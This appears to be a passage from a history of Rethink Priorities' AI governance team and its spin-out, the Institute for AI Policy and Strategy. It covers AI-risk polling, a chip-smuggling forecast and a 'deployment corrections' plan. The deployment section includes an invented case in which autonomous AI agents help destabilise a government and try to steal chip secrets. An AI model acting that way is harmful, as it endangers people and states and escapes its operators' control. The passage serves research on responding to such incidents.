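RP headlined its press release with the claim that most Americans believed reducing AI risk was a global priority. The polls support a weaker conclusion, that most people agreed with this claim when RP showed it to them but few were thinking about the subject much. In April, 72% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. In June, after the CAIS statement, 68% did, a change too small for RP to be sure that opinion had moved.

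Rethink Priorities made the same distinction in its report, warning that people who agreed with the CAIS statement might not support policies to put it into practice. Someone could also reject the statement's comparison with nuclear war and still want AI regulated.

AI Impacts' overview drew a similar conclusion from RP's polls. Most people supported regulation and a pause on some AI development, but fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. Even AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other topics.

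### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Americans have since become more supportive of AI regulation. Comparing polls by different organisations is a poor way to measure how much, so the best evidence comes from a pollster that repeated its own question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October 2026 that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation.

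The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults in September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC selects its panel at random, so the result does not depend on volunteers as RP's did.

In 2023, Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Differences between polls could account for nearly all of the apparent rise to 64% in September 2026, because Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported another poll from that month in which only half of voters held that view.

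Party now seems to affect views on AI more than it did in RP's pause question. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing development because he fears China will gain an advantage, while even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown.

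Most people still do not want a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI has also moved up the list of public concerns since RP's polls. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government aim. Navigator Research found that more people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, although inflation and the economy still came first.

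## From the AI governance team to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

RP's AI Governance and Strategy team (AIGS) began in the same longtermism department as the team that tried to launch megaprojects. That department grew from 3 people to 19 during 2022, and by June 2023 AIGS alone had 11 staff. RP spent about $2.6 million on AI in 2023, which was 23% of its spending and more than it spent on any other area except animal welfare.

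Aird (2023), one of the team's leaders, wrote in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* that the team wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by turning research into concrete recommendations and helping people in the field coordinate and recruit. It had recently narrowed its work to four areas. Two people worked on compute governance, meaning policy on the chips and computing power that AI needs. One studied China and its relations with the West on AI. Three worked on measures that the leading AI laboratories could adopt, and three on US regulation, mostly by advising contacts better placed to influence policy directly.

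Most of this work had started only that spring. Governments and the public had become interested in AI faster than the team expected, so it shifted some effort from companies to governments and domestic regulation. It also wanted shorter projects, because research on strategy was going out of date more quickly. The team planned to promote its own proposals more, which Aird thought would require a stronger "brand" and contacts outside its usual circle.

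### The survey of specialists

One of the team's larger projects had already had trouble with research going out of date. The project was a survey of AI governance specialists that Open Philanthropy commissioned and RP developed with Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee. Muehlhauser had written in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from AI.

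An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single project. In global health, a comparable goal is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Michael Aird and Max Räuker, writing under the forum names MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), listed 53 such goals for AI in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and asked people how they would feel about funding for each.

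They sent the survey to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes. Other questions covered how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

The public post did not include the findings. Readers had to request access to a summary and follow rules about sharing it. Aird approved every request, and in July 2023 opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the balance of risks and benefits seemed to have changed and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users.

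RP chose the respondents to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance, so their answers could show which goals that community favoured but not whether the goals would work. The timing was also unlucky, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and one of the authors conceded that readers might notice odd omissions as a result. Two training programmes nevertheless put the report on their reading lists.

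### How many chips could smugglers get into China?

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later, in *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) asked how many might get there anyway. They defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year, which is about how many A100s OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, by one estimate.

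They compared possible transit countries by their trade with China, ports, rule of law and likely demand for chips, and spoke to people who knew the chip trade and export enforcement. Ten places seemed the most likely routes, including Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. They then made rough calculations for two schemes that smugglers might use in 2025.

| | How smugglers would get the chips | Chips in 2025 | 95% interval | Computing power lost per dollar |
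|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Small orders from many distributors | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 20% |
| Real cloud companies as fronts | Bulk orders from Nvidia or server makers | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 3% |
| Overall forecast | Any method | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | not estimated |

The overall forecast assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would attempt large-scale smuggling and that the US would do nothing new to stop it. Grunewald and Aird actually expected less smuggling than this forecast. But the assumption about US policy made sense for their purpose, because including new countermeasures in the forecast would have made those measures look unnecessary.

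They used a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median is the square root of the product of the interval's endpoints, √(150 × 200,000), or about 5,500. The distribution also gives a roughly 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, did not know where exported chips were. Grunewald and Aird were confident that BIS should set up a registry of controlled chips abroad and that Congress should raise its budget by around $50 million. They also suggested studying four other measures, including licences for exports to key transit countries and stricter vetting of customers. They guessed that all six measures together would cut the chance of smuggling on that scale from one in five to one in twenty or less.

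A registry would be easy to cheat without inspections, so they proposed that BIS check chips at random. They calculated that if a million chips were abroad, checking 500 would give 90% confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 of them. Inspections would be more effective than this. If 10,000 chips were missing, each check would have a 1% chance of picking one, and the chance of *n* checks finding nothing would be 0.99ⁿ. About 230 checks would therefore give 90% confidence, and 500 would give more than 99%.

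Their forecast now looks much too low. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports a later estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist, of CNAS, that smugglers may have moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power for AI. RP was once Epoch's fiscal sponsor, so Epoch's estimate isn't fully independent of RP.

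Epoch's total covers several years and counts a faster chip as more than one H100, so the number of chips smuggled in 2025 may still have fallen within the 2023 forecast's interval. But it was very probably far above the median of 5,500, which Grunewald and Aird had based partly on a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from afar. They were right that smuggling would grow, and their underestimate strengthens the case for their advice that the US act before it did.

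In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* reported that the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, was still going through Congress. Grunewald and Aird had mentioned tracking features built into chips as a more severe alternative to their registry. Chatham House doubted that export controls alone would slow Chinese AI much, and smuggling was only one of its reasons.

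### What to do when a released model turns out to be dangerous

The laboratory team studied what a company should do if a model proves dangerous after release, either because testing missed a danger or because users found ways to make the model more capable. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins and illustrated the resulting plan with invented cases, but did not test it on a real company.

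A company can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid risky uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to decide in advance what would trigger such a correction, who could order it, and what customers would use instead. Companies would then monitor the model, make the correction when necessary, and afterwards repair the model and learn from the incident.

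In one of their cases, a company raises the number of prompts that users can send each hour. This makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent, and journalists discover that such agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are trying to steal American chip secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and informs its users and the authorities. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying those responsible and adding other safeguards. Without a list of approved customers, it would have had to either cut off emergency services or leave the agents running.

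The plan works only if the company controls access to the model. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models. They also recognised that withdrawing a model may lose a company customers to a less careful rival. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on either. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues suggested regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to offset the cost, but didn't work out any of them in detail.

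*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the plan in a broader set of defences. The question was still on the institute's agenda in November 2026, when its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, listed work on measures to "ensure a timely response to AI-powered threats".

### The launch of the institute

Both reports appeared under a new name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *Deployment Corrections* is dated 30 September 2023 and the smuggling report 4 October. These dates fit Matsakis's (2023) account in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that IAPS began publishing in late September. Aird was by then acting co-director of IAPS.

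IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gave the institute's mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. The institute would carry out its own long research projects and answer urgent questions from decision-makers. The announcement listed three teams, for regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. It omitted the laboratory team, though a later sentence still mentioned "the above four areas".

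The announcement did not explain why the team needed a new name. A reader of RP's 2023 summary later asked why it no longer listed any staff under AI governance or existential security. RP replied that former members of both teams were now working under "a new banner" that was better positioned to have the impact RP wanted. This fits the team's wish for a stronger brand. The new name may also have put some distance between the team and effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered from the fall of FTX, but RP did not give that as a reason.

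RP also said in its reply that it doesn't pass unrestricted donations on to special projects, so anyone who wanted to support one through RP had to restrict the gift to that project. IAPS therefore could not draw on the small pool of unrestricted funds that RP was trying to refill in late 2023.

### What the spin-out changed

In the 2023 spin-out, the team got its own name, leaders and website, and it set its own research agenda, but it did not become a separate legal entity. In April 2026, IAPS still named RP as its fiscal sponsor. RP's operations department handled IAPS's administration, and IAPS was accountable to RP's board.

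Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* describes what this arrangement usually involves. RP receives a project's grants, runs its payroll, and employs its staff through RP's American or British entity, or through a hiring company in other countries. It also handles tax and legal compliance, and can organise hiring and visas. Fees for new projects typically start at 14%. IAPS may have had different terms, since it began inside RP.

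Rethink Priorities expected projects that began inside it to either end or become independent after incubation, while projects brought by outsiders could pay it for continuing support. IAPS began inside Rethink Priorities but later used the arrangement for outside projects.

In late 2025 RP announced that IAPS would become a fully separate entity in 2026. Both organisations thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. Preparing for the separation had given RP's operations staff extra work. RP wanted its new AI Strategy team to do work that IAPS, with its focus on policy in Washington, was not doing.

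It is unclear whether the separation is complete. As of November 2026, IAPS's home page does not mention RP, but it doesn't state its legal status either. Two other projects, Epoch and Apollo Research, have already left RP's sponsorship.

### New leaders at RP and IAPS

Davis and Wildeford had run RP together since 2018. On 17 July 2024, *Rethink Priorities' CEO announcement* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) named Davis the sole chief executive. Wildeford stayed at RP to work on AI and continued as chief advisory executive of IAPS. Until then, Wildeford had held a senior post at IAPS while also helping to run RP, its sponsor. RP attributed the leadership change to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

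IAPS later recruited leaders from the US government. Jenny Marron, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, joined in October 2024 and became executive director in 2025. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also announced that Wildeford would become chief strategy officer. Zoe Williams, a co-author of *Deployment Corrections*, became managing director. Renan Araujo, who had scored megaproject ideas for RP in 2022, took charge of programmes to train and recruit people for AI policy. Leigh Nolan, a former senior defence official with 14 years in national security, became the next policy director, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*.

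The institute grew quickly in 2025. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* reports 10 new staff and more than 40 media appearances. The institute chose 29 policy fellows from over 5,600 applicants.

By November 2026 IAPS's research covered security, compute and international strategy. One featured paper proposed a policy on foreign access to American chips through cloud services. Grunewald and Aird had noted in 2023 that Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle chips if they could rent them through the cloud. Another featured paper proposed steering automated research towards safety and security. IAPS had described its purpose in 2023 as reducing risks, but it now offered to help policymakers and industry "protect innovation" while they dealt with major risks and opportunities. The new wording probably appeals to more people in Washington, but it doesn't show whether IAPS's recommendations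 had become milder.

### How independent is IAPS?

IAPS calls intellectual independence a core value and describes itself as nonpartisan. It takes no money from for-profit organisations, or from anyone else whose funding it believes might compromise that independence. The ban on corporate money matters because IAPS makes recommendations that could cost AI laboratories and chip makers a great deal. The rule on other donors is weaker, since IAPS itself decides which of them might compromise it.

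Most of its known funding came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs in January 2024. That was about three-quarters of the $3.9 million RP had sought for its AI governance work through the end of that year. A further $828,049 followed later in 2024.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded $272,000 for IAPS and pledged up to $300,000 more to match other donations. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) names RP as the charity that received the money for IAPS. Even if Tallinn paid the whole pledge, Open Philanthropy would still have provided 87% of the total from these three grants. IAPS may have had other donors.

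In October 2023, Matsakis described IAPS as one of several new think tanks with links to effective altruism, and reported that Open Philanthropy had given RP $2.7 million the year before to study AI governance. According to an unnamed source, IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The connection was already public, since the smuggling report, published two weeks earlier, credited its recommendations to a memo that Grunewald had written with Fist. IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* later presented a paper by the two.

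Matsakis's more serious criticism was that these groups were all preoccupied with AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet, and that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this "bubble". IAPS's funding policy does not address this, because a foundation can let researchers reach their own conclusions and still influence a field by choosing whom to fund. A foundation can also change its priorities, as RP's animal researchers learned in 2024 when Good Ventures stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates.

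None of this shows that a funder altered IAPS's findings, and the smuggling report is good evidence that IAPS is willing to have its work checked. Grunewald and Aird published their assumptions, code and very wide margins of error. They also noted that a reviewer with more expertise on China disagreed with their view that stricter enforcement would hardly affect relations with Beijing. But IAPS, like AIGS before it, also does unpublished work, which outsiders can't check in the same way.
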